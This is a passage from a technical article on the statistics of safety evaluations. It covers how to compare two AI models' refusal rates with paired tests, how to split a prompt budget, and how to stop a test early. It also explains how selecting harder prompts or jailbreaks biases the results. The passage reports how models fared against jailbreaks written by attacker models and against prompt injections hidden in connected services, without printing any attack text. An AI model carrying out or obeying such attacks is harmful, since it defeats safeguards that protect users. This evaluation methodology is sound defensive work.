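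If the decision depends on which model is safer, the evaluator needs a larger budget or prompts on which the models disagree more often. When the models disagree on 8% of prompts, detecting a three-to-one split in those disagreements takes about 390 prompts, a sixteenth of the number needed when they disagree on 0.5%. But if the evaluator gets more disagreement by using harder prompts, such as disguised requests, the result doesn't show how the models compare on direct requests.

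## Learning the disagreement rates and adjusting the split

The three-battery example assumed discordance rates of 0.5%, 8% and 20%, but an evaluator doesn't know these rates before running both models. A study planned without estimating them can end with too little data. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) compared ways of writing software tests by counting how many planted bugs each one caught. The researchers didn't calculate power beforehand. On three of the four programs they could score, the tests caught nearly every bug, which left very few discordant pairs for one of the two hypotheses. The paper could conclude only that there was "no effect detectable at this design's power".

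### Where a planning rate can come from

Earlier versions of the model are the easiest source of disagreement rates. An evaluator who kept the answers of the last two versions can count how often they disagreed on each battery. This count is a reasonable guide to a minor update, but a poor one if the developer has since trained against the behaviour being tested. For instance, the refusal rate on disguised biological requests rose by 87.9 percentage points between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. The two models therefore disagreed on at least 87.9% of the prompts, while earlier pairs of versions may have disagreed on far fewer.

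Published results help most if they include a label for every prompt, because readers can then count how often two models disagree. Refusal rates alone give only a range for the disagreement rate. If two models refuse 95% and 97% of harmful prompts, they disagree on between 2% and 8% of those prompts. Depending on where the rate falls in that range, detecting the 2-point difference takes about 385 to 1,560 prompts.

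A rate from either source applies only to similar sampling settings, because models that choose their words partly at random can give different answers to the same prompt. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave medical AI agents the same case repeatedly and counted how often their decisions changed. Across six models, between 2.5% and 23.7% of pairs of runs disagreed. Setting the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero removed the disagreement in three of four locally run models, but the decisions of a model hosted by an outside company still varied between runs.

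The expected disagreement between two models on a prompt is the average of their self-disagreement rates plus the square of the difference between their refusal probabilities. If one model refuses a prompt 90% of the time and the other 80%, they disagree on 26% of attempts, and 25 of those 26 percentage points come from randomness within each model. A disagreement rate measured at a high temperature can therefore be much too high for planning a test at temperature zero.

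A pilot avoids these problems because it runs the two models being compared, with the settings planned for the full test, on a sample of the test prompts. But it must be large enough to include some disagreements.

### How small pilots fail

Suppose the evaluator runs a pilot of 100 prompts from each battery, and the true discordance rate on direct harmful requests is 0.5%. The chance of finding no discordant pair in that battery is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or 61%. A plug-in rule, which treats the pilot's estimates as the true rates, would then give the battery no prompts in the main run, because Neyman allocation is proportional to √ψ. There is also a 30% chance of finding exactly one discordant pair, which gives an estimate of 1%, twice the true rate. With 100 prompts, the estimate is always a whole percentage, so it can never equal 0.5%.

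The same pilot works well on the other two batteries, where the evaluator can expect about 8 discordant pairs in one and 20 in the other, give or take 3 or 4. For the direct battery, the evaluator needs 598 prompts for a 95% chance of finding even one discordant pair, and about 800, or two fifths of the budget, to estimate the rate with a standard error of half its value.

If the true rate is 0.5%, giving the direct battery only its 100 pilot prompts and dividing the remaining 1,900 between the other two batteries raises the standard error of the average across batteries only from 0.60 points to 0.61. Claims about harmful requests become much less reliable, because a new model that complied with 2% of direct requests would have a 13% chance of getting through the pilot without a failure.

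Undersampling a battery also makes the estimated average less accurate if the battery has a large weight. *TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) simulated estimating a model's overall error rate from five groups of questions. The largest group made up half the population and had an error rate of 2%, so a small pilot would usually find no errors there. Depending on the budget, a two-stage plug-in rule had a mean squared error 3.8 to 37.9 times that of Neyman allocation with the true variances, compared with only 1.4 to 1.5 times for an equal split.

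In a replay of real data to estimate how often a classifier mislabelled online comments, the plug-in rule's error rose from 1.3 times the ideal split's error with 100 labels to 15.7 times with 2,000. This is probably because a neglected group keeps only its few pilot labels, so its error stays the same while the ideal split's error shrinks.

A small pilot can be unreliable even when it finds some variation in every group. Cai and Rafi (2022), in *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots*, studied experiments that compare a treated group with a control group. With a pilot of 20 people and normally distributed outcomes, the plug-in rule was worse than an equal split whenever the ratio of the two standard deviations was between 0.70 and 1.43. A pilot of 50 narrowed that range to 0.81–1.23. With strongly skewed outcomes, the range was 0.49–2.22 for a pilot of 20 and 0.64–1.61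 for a pilot of 50.

Neyman allocation can at best halve the variance of an equal split between two groups, but a bad pilot can increase it without limit. Typical increases are smaller. When the two groups were equally variable, a pilot of 20 increased the mean squared error by 3% for normal outcomes and by up to 26% for heavy-tailed outcomes (those with occasional extreme values). With a pilot of 50, the increases were 1.5% to 13%.

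Rare disagreements behave like heavy-tailed outcomes, since nearly every prompt scores 0 and a few score +1 or −1. The usual measure of heavy tails, kurtosis, equals 1/ψ when the models' refusal rates are the same. That is 5 at a discordance rate of 20% and 200 at 0.5%. Cai and Rafi give an approximate formula for the pilot size at which the plug-in rule starts to beat an equal split:

m = (k₁ + k₂ − 2) / (4(1 − r)²)

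where k₁ and k₂ are the two kurtoses and r is the ratio of the standard deviations. For two saturated batteries with rates of 0.5% and 0.3%, the formula gives about 2,600 prompts, and they found it far too optimistic for some heavy-tailed data. An evaluator should therefore divide prompts equally between two such batteries and rely on pilots only for large contrasts, such as 0.5% against 20%.

### Dividing the budget after an empty pilot

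The simplest remedy is to smooth the estimate by using (d + ½)/(m + 1) instead of d/m, where d is the number of discordant pairs and m is the number of pilot prompts. The smoothed estimate is never zero. With no discordant pairs in 100 prompts, it is 0.495%.

The next table shows how a separate main run of 2,000 prompts would be divided if the pilots found 0, 8 and 20 discordant pairs. The standard errors use the true rates.

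| Rule | Direct harmful | Disguised harmful | Harmless | Standard error of the average (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neyman allocation with the true rates | 177 | 706 | 1,117 | 0.60 |
| Plug-in | 0 | 775 | 1,225 | no estimate |
| Smoothed estimates | 174 | 715 | 1,111 | 0.60 |
| Offset of 0.75 | 503 | 693 | 804 | 0.64 |
| Minimum of 628 direct requests | 628 | 532 | 840 | 0.66 |
| Equal split | 667 | 667 | 666 | 0.69 |

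Smoothing does so well here partly by luck, because its estimate of 0.495% is almost exactly the true rate. If the true rate were 0.05%, the estimate would be ten times too high, and the battery would get about 170 prompts when 60 would be ideal. That excess would do much less harm than giving the battery no prompts.

With a minimum sample, the pilot's estimate for the direct battery hardly matters. If the minimum is 628 prompts, the estimate changes the split only when it exceeds about 11%. Morikawa and colleagues also recommend minimum quotas.

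Cai and Rafi suggest raising the estimated ratio of standard deviations to a power between 0 and 1, which moves the split closer to equal. This reduces the influence of noisy estimates, but zero raised to any positive power is still zero. Their version of the plug-in rule therefore uses an equal split whenever a pilot shows no variation, which would happen 61% of the time in the example.

#### Adding an offset

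Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, avoid a pilot of the target model by using a smaller, cheaper model to predict which questions will be informative. The smaller model answers every question ten times. The researchers put questions on which all ten answers mean the same thing into one group, and sort the rest into four groups according to how much the answers vary. Within each group, they compute p, the average share of answers that agree with the most common one. A group of N questions then gets labels in proportion to

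N × (√(p(1−p)) + 0.75)

The square root substitutes for the unknown standard deviation of the target model's errors. If the small model always agrees with itself, p is 1 and the square root is zero, but the offset of 0.75 keeps the group in the sample. The adjustment to sampling in proportion to size is cautious, because the square root can't exceed 0.5 and so no group is sampled at more than 1.67 times the rate of another.

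The exact offset matters little. On one benchmark, offsets between 0.5 and 1 gave a mean squared error about 84% as large as that of simple random sampling. The figure was 86.2% for an offset of 2 and 87.6% for an offset of 5.

To match the precision of simple random sampling, the method needed 22.9% fewer labels on average across four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Labels with random sampling | Labels with the offset method | Saving |
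|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux | 200 | 144 | 28.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 340 | 266 | 21.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 30 | 22 | 26.7% |
| MMBench | 80 | 68 | 15.0% |

These are capability benchmarks with answers that a program can check, and the researchers estimated one model's accuracy at a time, so a refusal comparison may not bring the same saving. A small model that refuses every direct request can't help predict which of those requests two larger models will disagree on. A poor small model makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, because the method samples at random within each group and weights the results by group size.

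#### Pooling estimates and reusing the pilot

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs*, address the related problem of how many times to run a model on each task when its answers vary. They run a short pilot on every task and use the results from all the tasks to improve the estimate for each one. For example, suppose tasks in a benchmark succeed 90% of the time on average, and that average is given the same weight as ten observed answers. A task that succeeds in all four pilot runs then gets an estimated variance of 0.062 instead of zero.

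Across 107 combinations of model and benchmark, this reduced the variance of the overall score by an average of 12.8% with eight runs per task and 33.6% with 64. Knowing the true success rates would have reduced it by about 60%. For refusal tests, an evaluator could pool several batteries of direct harmful requests in the same way. Pooling harmful requests with harmless ones would make less sense, since the evaluator chose the two kinds for the difference in how models treat them.

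Shen and colleagues also fix the pilot's size and its weight in the final estimate beforehand, and they run every task at least once more after the pilot. These rules prevent the pilot's results from biasing the estimate. Suppose an evaluator runs 100 direct requests, stops if there are no discordant pairs, and otherwise runs 200 more and pools the results. The extra requests correct pilots that found too many discordant pairs, but not those that found none by chance, so the estimate is too low on average. If the true discordance rate is 0.5%, the average estimate is 0.30%, and the estimated difference between the models shrinks by the same proportion.

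#### Sampling from plausible variances

TS-Neyman, the method that Morikawa and colleagues propose, keeps learning throughout the run. It begins with at least two samples from each group and repeats these steps:

1. For each group, calculate a probability distribution over plausible values of its variance, given the results so far.
2. Draw one value at random from each distribution.
3. Calculate how much one more sample from each group would reduce the variance of the average if the drawn values were correct.
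4. Take the next sample from the group with the largest reduction, then update its distribution.

A group with few samples has a wide distribution, so the variance drawn for it is sometimes high, and it gets another sample even if its results so far are all the same. As samples accumulate, the distribution narrows and the random draws matter less. Morikawa and colleagues prove that the split converges to Neyman allocation.

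TS-Neyman's mean squared error stayed within about 15% of the ideal in the simulation where the plug-in rules failed badly, and within about 8% on the online comments. Of 2,000 labels, it assigned 695 to the group on which the classifier was least confident, close to the ideal 703. A rule that always split labels using its latest variance estimates assigned that group 1,506.

The method works best when the evaluator can grade each answer before choosing the next prompt, and delayed or batched grading can affect its early choices. A saturated battery still needs its minimum sample. When comparing two models, the evaluator should base the method's choices only on whether each pair was discordant, not on which model refused, because using the direction can invalidate the final test.

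### Revising sample sizes from the number of discordant pairs

The first part of the main run can serve as the pilot. The evaluator counts the discordant pairs so far and revises the remaining sample sizes. *Blinded sample size review for McNemar's test* (Schepers, Brannath and colleagues, 2026) shows that the exact test stays valid if this review is blinded, meaning that the evaluator sees only the count and not which model refused in each discordant pair.

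If the two models have the same true refusal rate, each discordant pair is equally likely to be one in which only A refuses or one in which only B refuses, as in the ordinary McNemar test. The first stage produces d₁ discordant pairs, and the evaluator uses that number to choose the size of the second stage, which produces another d₂. This choice doesn't bias the result, because d₁ doesn't depend on which model refused in each pair. The total number of pairs in which only A refuses therefore follows the same distribution as the number of heads in d₁ + d₂ fair coin tosses, as it would with a fixed sample size, so the evaluator can apply the usual exact McNemar test to all the pairs without correction.

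Random answers don't upset this argument. As Bellibatlu and colleagues point out, the test is valid with one answer per model to each prompt.

The argument does require several conditions:

- The prompts are independent, and both stages draw them at random from the same battery.
- The rule for revising the sample size uses nothing that reveals direction.
- The final test includes every discordant pair from both stages.
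- The evaluator fixes the difference worth detecting, the significance level and the maximum sample size before the run.

Totals can reveal which model refuses more often. In the earlier comparison of 200 prompts, Model A refused 190. An evaluator who knows that figure and learns that both models refused 188 can work out that A alone refused two prompts. Since there were eight discordant pairs, B alone must have refused the other six. A script should therefore report only the number of discordant pairs in each battery and hide the other counts until the run ends.

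#### What happens if the evaluator looks at direction

Suppose an evaluator repeats the exact test after every discordant pair and stops as soon as p falls below 0.05. If the models have the same refusal rate, the first six pairs all go the same way in 3.1% of runs, which produces a false positive. Other runs first reach significance at 8–1 after nine pairs, which raises the total chance of a false positive to 5.5%, or at 10–2 after twelve pairs, which raises it to 7.1%. Each test alone has a false-positive rate below 5%, but repeating it gives more chances for a false positive. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) notes that the error rate keeps increasing as the test is repeated on accumulating data.

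Using the number of discordant pairs to decide whether to extend the run doesn't have this effect, because that number doesn't show which model refused more often. An evaluator who extends the run after seeing five discordant pairs does so whether they split 5–0 or 3–2. Extending it only after a 5–0 split would give a promising result another chance to reach significance.

#### Simulated power and sample sizes

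Schepers and colleagues developed their method for a trial of two surgical treatments for childhood glaucoma. They planned for a difference of 15 percentage points in success rates and a discordance rate of 20%, so seven eighths of the discordant pairs would favour the better treatment. After the first stage, the method estimates the discordance rate and calculates the power of each possible second-stage size, given the discordant pairs already observed. It then selects the smallest size that gives at least 80% power.

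They simulated 10,000 trials for each of four first-stage sizes:

| First stage | Average second stage | Average total | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 80.7 | 95.7 | 83.0% |
| 30 | 54.8 | 84.8 | 85.1% |
| 45 | 35.1 | 80.1 | 84.8% |
| 60 | 19.1 | 79.1 | 85.5% |

A trial planned with the correct discordance rate would have needed 72 pairs. Learning the rate during the trial therefore increased the average sample size by 10% to 33%, with the largest increase when the first stage was smallest. When the first stage has too few discordant pairs, the second stage becomes very large, and the savings when the first stage has too many don't make up for this.

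Other rules err in the opposite direction. *Blinded sample size re-estimation accounting for uncertainty in mid-trial estimation* (2026) simulated trials with continuous outcomes. With an internal pilot of two subjects, a standard rule achieved about 66% power, while a rule that allowed for uncertainty in the pilot's estimate achieved about 80%.

The evaluator must also decide in advance whether the difference or the split stays fixed when the discordance rate changes, because a choice made after seeing the number of discordant pairs could justify either a smaller sample or a larger one. Suppose the plan for disguised requests assumed a discordance rate of 8% and a difference of 4 points, so the discordant pairs would split three to one and the test would need 385 prompts. The first 100 prompts produce four discordant pairs, suggesting a rate of 4%. If the evaluator still wants to detect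 a 4-point difference, every discordant pair would have to go the same way, and about 190 prompts are enough. If the evaluator wants to detect a three-to-one split, the difference is only 2 points and the test needs about 780 prompts.

#### Batteries with very few disagreements

Schepers and colleagues used discordance rates between 17.5% and 30% in their simulations. At a rate of 0.5%, a first stage of 30 prompts has an 86% chance of producing no discordant pairs. The estimated rate is then zero, and no second stage appears large enough to give adequate power. The evaluator could smooth the estimate, but the smoothed value would depend almost entirely on the smoothing method.

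A simpler plan is to set a target number of discordant pairs and run prompts until the comparison reaches it or the budget runs out. The evaluator doesn't need to know the discordance rate beforehand. For a three-to-one split, the target is about 31 pairs. If the direct battery has produced only two discordant pairs after 600 prompts, the evaluator can drop the comparison, keep the bound on the failure rate and spend the remaining budget elsewhere.

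The coin-toss argument applies only to the test for a difference, not to a claim that failures or disagreements are rare, because the evidence for that claim is the count itself. To show that a failure rate is below 1%, an evaluator can plan for 300 prompts with no failures or 628 with up to two. Either plan has about a 5% chance of passing a model whose rate is exactly 1%. If the evaluator starts with the first plan and switches to the second after one or two failures, the chance rises to 8.1%. Sample sizes for bounds and no-harm claims should stay fixed unless the plan includes a correction.

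#### A two-stage division

The minimum samples from the earlier plan (628 direct requests, 385 disguised ones and 496 harmless ones) make a good first stage. Suppose they yield 3, 31 and 50 discordant pairs, respectively. The smoothed discordance rates are then 0.6%, 8.2% and 10.2%. The rate for harmless requests is only about half what the evaluator expected.

Applying Neyman allocation with the same minimums now gives 628 direct requests, 648 disguised ones and 724 harmless ones. Compared with the original plan, this moves 116 prompts from the harmless battery to the disguised one, where they are more useful. The test for a difference on disguised requests can use all 648. The bound on direct requests should use only the first 628 prompts, and the no-harm claim on harmless requests only the first 496, because those numbers did not depend on the results. The remaining harmless prompts still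 improve the estimate of the average.

### Stopping early while looking at the results

Blinded review hides which model is ahead, so an evaluator can't use it to stop a run when one model has a clear lead. Stopping for that reason requires a test that accounts for repeated checks of which model is ahead.

Group sequential tests fix the number of looks at the data in advance and set a stricter p-value limit at each look than a single test would. Under Stuart Pocock's 1977 scheme, five evenly spaced looks each require a p-value below about 0.016 to keep the overall false-positive rate at 5%. This raises the smallest significant split in the exact McNemar test from 6–0 to 7–0.

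*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) applied Pocock's scheme to 1,000 pairs of models from a leaderboard for systems that process images and text. When the scores differed by more than 2 points, early stopping usually saved at least 60% of the questions. When they differed by less than 1.2 points, the comparison typically used the whole benchmark and still found no significant difference. Allowing the test to also stop once it had shown that the two models were within 2 points of each other saved many of those questions.

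Arviv and colleagues also compared their sequential method with a fixed sample of 1,200 questions. The sequential method distinguished 76% of the pairs and the fixed sample 55%, but the sequential method could continue through all 14,400 questions. They acknowledge that the fixed-size test is more powerful for the same number of samples. Their method relies on a normal approximation, which is unreliable on a saturated battery, so an evaluator should calculate the limits from exact binomial probabilities.

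*Are We Testing Too Much* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten benchmarks, also warns that comparing models with similar scores may require almost the full benchmark. Two models nearly always have similar scores on a saturated battery, so early stopping is more likely to save money on disguised and harmless requests.

#### Tests that allow a look after every prompt

Anytime-valid tests let the evaluator check the results after every response and stop for any reason. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) contrasts them with group sequential tests, which require the evaluator to schedule the checks in advance. Many anytime-valid tests work like a series of bets. To test whether Model B refuses more often than Model A, the evaluator starts with an evidence score of 1 and chooses a stake, say 0.5. The evaluator then multiplies the score by 1.5 when only B refuses a prompt, multiplies it by 0.5 when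 only A refuses, and leaves it unchanged when both models refuse or neither does.

If the models have the same refusal rate, the average multiplier is 1, so the score does not grow on average. Ville's inequality then guarantees at most a 1 in 20 chance that the score ever reaches 20, however often the evaluator checks it. The evaluator can therefore stop and claim a difference as soon as the score reaches 20. *Pooling Sequential Evidence Across Hypotheses* (2026) uses this approach to compare pairs of language models within groups of questions, with a stake of 0.25. *Safe Sequential Testing and Effect Estimation in Stratified Count Data* (2023) extends such tests to counts from several subpopulations, which could suit several batteries of the same kind.

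The betting test allows stopping at any time, but this requires extra discordant pairs. If every discordant pair favours B, a fixed one-sided test needs five, while the betting test needs eight with a stake of 0.5 and fourteen with a stake of 0.25. At a discordance rate of 0.5%, an 80% chance of finding enough pairs requires about 1,340 prompts for the fixed test, 2,050 for the betting test with a stake of 0.5 and 3,400 with a stake of 0.25. A stake of 1 needs only five pairs, but a single pair in the other direction permanently reduces the score to zero.

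A medical example shows the same difficulty with rare events. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) replayed an old trial with 100 patients in each group, in which 7% died on one treatment and 1% on the other. The score peaked at 15.3, but a one-sided test at the 2.5% level requires 40.

When disagreements are common, early stopping can offset much of this disadvantage. If disagreements split three to one, a stake of 0.5 increases the score by about 14% per discordant pair, so the score reaches 20 after about two dozen pairs on average. A fixed one-sided test with 80% power also needs about 25 pairs. But some runs take much longer, so the evaluator must have more prompts in reserve. *Anytime Valid Tests of Conditional Independence Under Model-X* (2022) reports the same pattern in simulations of a different kind of test, where the maximum sample was larger than for a fixed-size test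 but the average was no larger.

Stopping early saves the most samples when the effect is larger than planned. In simulated survey experiments, *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) found that when the effect was 25% larger than planned, researchers could stop with more than 20% of the sample unused, on average. *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (2026) instead fixes the maximum sample in advance and, at each look, predicts whether the ordinary test would be significant at the end.

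An evaluator who stops early also needs a different interval for the size of the difference. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that an ordinary 95% confidence interval may contain the true value less than 95% of the time when the data determine the stopping point. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that all contain the true value in at least 95% of repeated runs, so the interval at any stopping point is valid. Each interval is wider than an ordinary one from the same number of prompts.

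For most refusal tests, a blinded review is enough, because running a few hundred unnecessary single prompts costs little. Looking at the direction of the disagreements is more useful for multi-turn conversations or answers that need expert graders, where stopping halfway could save days of work. With either method, the stopping rule belongs in the plan, along with the stake or the schedule of looks.

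## Replacing a saturated battery with harder or selected prompts

If both models refuse every prompt in a battery, reallocating samples can't create disagreements, but the evaluator can change the prompts. Harder prompts often separate models that the old prompts could not, but they also change what the refusal rate means, especially if the evaluator picks prompts that a model has already failed.

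### How OpenAI replaced its standard set

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports results on two sets of requests for disallowed content. Recent models scored almost perfectly on the older, standard set, and OpenAI concluded that it was no longer useful for measuring incremental change. For example, the earlier o3 model scored slightly higher than GPT-5's reasoning model on personal data, and OpenAI attributed the difference to noise. The newer set, Production Benchmarks, consists of multi-turn conversations based on real use. OpenAI planned to stop publishing results for the older set.

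With the new set, GPT-5's faster model did significantly better than its predecessor, GPT-4o, on two categories of illicit requests, and significantly worse on threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation.

The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), for two open-weight models from OpenAI, shows how much the change of prompts mattered. It gives the share of answers that a grader model did not find unsafe:

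| Category and set | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | o4-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing, standard set | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Violent wrongdoing, Production Benchmarks | 81.7% | 74.4% | 84.5% | 63.3% |
| Non-violent wrongdoing, standard set | 100% | 98.3% | 99.1% | 98.3% |
| Non-violent wrongdoing, Production Benchmarks | 69.2% | 65.6% | 65.8% | 57.3% |

Four models that tied at 100% on violent wrongdoing differed by up to 21 points on the new set. By the paired formula, an evaluator would need about 30 to 85 such conversations to detect the gap between o4-mini and GPT-4o, depending on how much their failures overlap.

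#### Harder sets can be small, and they saturate too

Parts of the replacement were nearly saturated by the time of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). Seven models from GPT-5.1 onwards scored between 98.7% and 100% on non-violent wrongdoing. GPT-5.1 resisted 64.9% of a set of prompt injections hidden in connected services such as email, GPT-5.2 resisted 97.1%, GPT-5.4 99.8% and GPT-5.5 all of them. OpenAI later retired this set along with a companion set on which GPT-5.6 Sol still failed 9% of the time, so readers of the next card can't tell whether GPT-6 Astra did better or worse on the companion set.

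Harder prompts also help less if there are few of them. OpenAI doesn't publish the number of conversations in each category, but all seven models' scores on extremism are consistent with a set of 53. If so, GPT-5.4's 100% and GPT-5.5's 92.5% differ by only four failures, and the 7.5-point gap would not be significant in an exact McNemar test.

Anthropic made harmful requests less explicit to test Claude Opus 4.6. This approach avoids selecting prompts because a particular model failed them, but it doesn't guarantee failures. Opus 4.6 failed on fewer than 1% of those requests.

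### What selecting failures does to a score

OpenAI's 2026 cards describe Production Benchmarks as deliberately difficult and built around cases where existing models "were not yet giving ideal responses". OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. The rates are unrepresentative for two separate reasons, which a small invented example illustrates.

Suppose an evaluator has 10,000 harmful prompts. Model A always fails on 100 of them, fails one time in ten on another 1,000, and never fails on the other 8,900. A first run produces about 200 failures, or 2%, half of them on prompts that A fails only occasionally. The evaluator keeps those 200 prompts as a harder battery.

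Model B, the successor to A, also fails 2% of the time across the 10,000 prompts, so it is no safer overall. It fails occasionally on the same 1,000 prompts as A. It always fails on 100 prompts, but A always fails on only 50 of those and always refuses the other 50.

| | Model A, first run | Model A, second run | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures on all 10,000 prompts | 200 (2%) | 200 (2%) | 200 (2%) |
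| Failures on the 200 selected prompts | 200 (100%) | 110 (55%) | 60 (30%) |

Model A's failure rate on the selected prompts falls from 100% to 55% when they are rerun, although the model has not changed. This is regression to the mean. Some prompts were selected because A happened to fail on them once, and it usually refuses them the next time. If the evaluator compared A's first run with B's results, B's failure rate would appear to be 70 percentage points lower.

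Running A again removes that part of the error, but B still appears 25 points better because the battery contains every prompt that A always fails and leaves out the 50 that only B always fails. On the second run, only A fails about 59 of the selected prompts and only B fails about 9, a difference with a p-value far below one in a million. Across all 10,000 prompts, there would be about 140 that only A fails and about 140 that only B fails.

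Selection thus raised the discordance rate from 2.8% to 34%, as an evaluator short of discordant pairs would want, but it also made the comparison misleading. Adding more prompts selected in the same way would only make the wrong answer more statistically significant. The same problem arises in over-refusal tests if an evaluator collects harmless requests that the old model refused.

OpenAI doesn't say which models the cases in Production Benchmarks came from, so it is hard to know which models the selection disadvantages. The set does not always favour the latest model. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 all scored 100% on extremism, while the newer GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 models scored lower.

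### Jailbreaks written against earlier models

The direction of selection is clearer in the fixed jailbreak set that OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra. Because attacker models wrote the prompts against earlier GPT models, OpenAI says that those models' low refusal rates are expected. The gap between Astra and its predecessor on harmful biological requests depends greatly on the prompts:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gap (points) |
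|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ordinary biology set, severe requests: safe answers | 94.3% | 99.8% | 5.5 |
| Outside test by SecureBio, with safeguards on: refusals | 66.2% | 82.9% | 16.7 |
| Jailbreaks written against earlier models, severe requests: refusals | 10.3% | 98.2% | 87.9 |

The three tests use different scoring and settings, so the gaps aren't strictly comparable. Astra did better on all three, which is good evidence that it is more robust. But the largest gap is 16 times the smallest, and the 87.9-point gap doesn't measure the improvement that an ordinary user, or an attacker starting afresh on Astra, would find.

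OpenAI doesn't report a separate score for the half of the jailbreaks that came from the held-out attacker, but the combined score gives a lower bound. Even if all of Astra's failures came from that half, it still refused 96.4% of those jailbreaks on severe biological requests and 83% on cybersecurity requests.

The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is still unfair with the held-out attacker, because that attacker also wrote its prompts to defeat earlier models. A fairer test gives the same attacker the same number of attempts against each model. OpenAI also ran roughly this kind of test, in which attackers converse with the model and adjust to its answers, and Astra again did better than its predecessors.

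Extra samples from the severe biological jailbreaks can't show how the two models compare on jailbreaks written against Astra. The models already disagree on so many of these prompts, nearly always in Astra's favour, that eight would be enough to find a significant difference more than 90% of the time. OpenAI's confidence intervals suggest that it used nearly 400, which does give a tighter estimate of Astra's own failure rate.

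### An enriched subset

A less extreme approach is to enrich a battery by increasing the share of prompts whose results are likely to change. Kadadekar (2026) gives an example in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, which compares three small models' answers to the same prompts at different batch sizes. Servers often process several users' requests together in a batch. This can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and the resulting rounding differences sometimes change a model's answer even at temperature zero.

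In the full set, 0.51% of safety labels changed. These labels cover bias and truthfulness as well as refusal. Chimeraforge's *Technical Report 138 v2* (2026) documents a follow-up that retested the same three models on a smaller set of prompts, chosen because their score had been near the middle of the scale or their label had changed in the first run. The follow-up found 27 changes in 1,605 comparisons, or 1.68%. At the original rate, finding 27 changes would have taken about 5,300 comparisons, so selecting prompts this way cut the number of comparisons by more than two thirds.

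The 1.68% figure is specific to that mixture of prompts. A stricter selection would have raised it, and adding prompts that the models always refuse would have lowered it. Kadadekar also took 55 cases whose labels had changed before and reran them on different hardware. The labels changed again in 22 of them, or 40%. Regression to the mean predicts such a drop from 100%, since the cases were selected because their labels had changed, although the new hardware may also have contributed. Kadadekar states that the result is not a new estimate for the population, and a later manual review reduced the original 0.51% to about 0.16%.

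Retesting the same models on selected prompts can also make a pattern specific to those models look general. In the enriched subset, safety labels changed four times as often as labels on tests of knowledge and reasoning, close to the ratio of 3.7 in the first run. Of the 22 safety changes with a clear direction, 16 went from refusal to compliance. When Kadadekar extended the study to 15 models, both patterns disappeared: the ratio was 0.94, and only 81 of 240 changes went towards compliance. The retest on the enriched subset had shown that the first result was repeatable on the original three models, but it could not show that other models behave the same way.

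### Finding differences and estimating how common they are

A selected battery is good for detecting whether anything has changed, but estimating how often failures occur in use requires a sample of ordinary requests. For such a sample, OpenAI took past conversations with GPT-5.5 and had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new final answer to each. From the results, OpenAI forecast that about 8.6 per 100,000 of Sol's answers would break its harassment policy.

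The two kinds of test can rank models differently. On sexual content, GPT-5.5 failed on 5.6% of the Production Benchmarks conversations and Sol on 5.2%. In the simulated traffic, GPT-5.5 failed about 0.05% of the time and Sol about 0.07%. GPT-5.5's failure rate was thus about a hundred times as high on the benchmark. Neither difference between the models is strong evidence by itself, because the benchmark gap is tiny and OpenAI tested the simulated one at a lenient 10% significance level without correcting for the number of categories. Still, a reader who had only the benchmark results would have no reason to suspect a rise in the simulated traffic.

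Failures are so rare that, with representative samples and separate conversations for each model, detecting a halving of the failure rate from 8.6 per 100,000 would take roughly 550,000 conversations per model. This is why evaluators turn to harder prompts.

If the selected prompts came from a known pool, an evaluator can recover the pool's failure rate by also testing a random sample of the prompts left out. In the invented example, the 200 selected prompts are 2% of the pool and the other 9,800 are 98%. On fresh answers, Model A fails on 55% of the selected prompts and about 0.9% of the rest, while Model B fails on 30% and 1.4%. Weighting each group by its share of the pool gives the correct rate of 2% for both models. The random sample reveals B's new failures, so the evaluator can't leave it out to save money. This method doesn't work for a set such as OpenAI's jailbreaks, because attackers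 wrote those prompts for the purpose and there is no larger pool to sample.

### Rules for changing the prompts

The answers used to choose prompts should not count in the results. The simplest way to ensure this is to choose prompts using one model and test other models on them. To compare Models A and B, the evaluator can select prompts that a third model fails. Preferably, the third model is no more closely related to A than to B, since models from the same family may share weaknesses.

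If only A and B are available, the evaluator can select prompts that either model fails and then collect fresh answers from both. This is fairer than selecting on A alone, but it can still bias the comparison. If A fails on the same prompts every time while B's failures are scattered, more of A's failures will recur in the second run, and A will look worse. At temperature zero, a second run mostly repeats the first, so it can't separate selecting the prompts from comparing the models. In that case, the evaluator should use the failures only as a guide for writing new prompts.

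When a harder battery replaces an old one, the evaluator should keep a fixed random sample of the old prompts and run it on every new model. By the rule of three, 300 prompts are enough to catch a model that complies with 1% or more of the old requests. The sample should be random because a set selected for difficulty could miss a regression on requests that every earlier model refused. OpenAI keeps old jailbreaks for this kind of regression testing and found no material regressions on them for Astra.

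Testers also need to run the same models on both batteries at the changeover, as OpenAI did in 2025, so readers can see how much of a drop in scores comes from the prompts. Otherwise, a fall from 99% on the old set to 80% on the new one could come from a harder test or a worse model.

A battery of harder harmful requests should also include harmless ones, because otherwise a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. In SecureBio's test, Astra refused more of the harmful requests than GPT-5.6 Sol but also allowed fewer of the harmless ones (95.3%, down from 99%). OpenAI likewise cautions that some of the higher jailbreak scores of GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model in the same family, may reflect a broader tendency to refuse.

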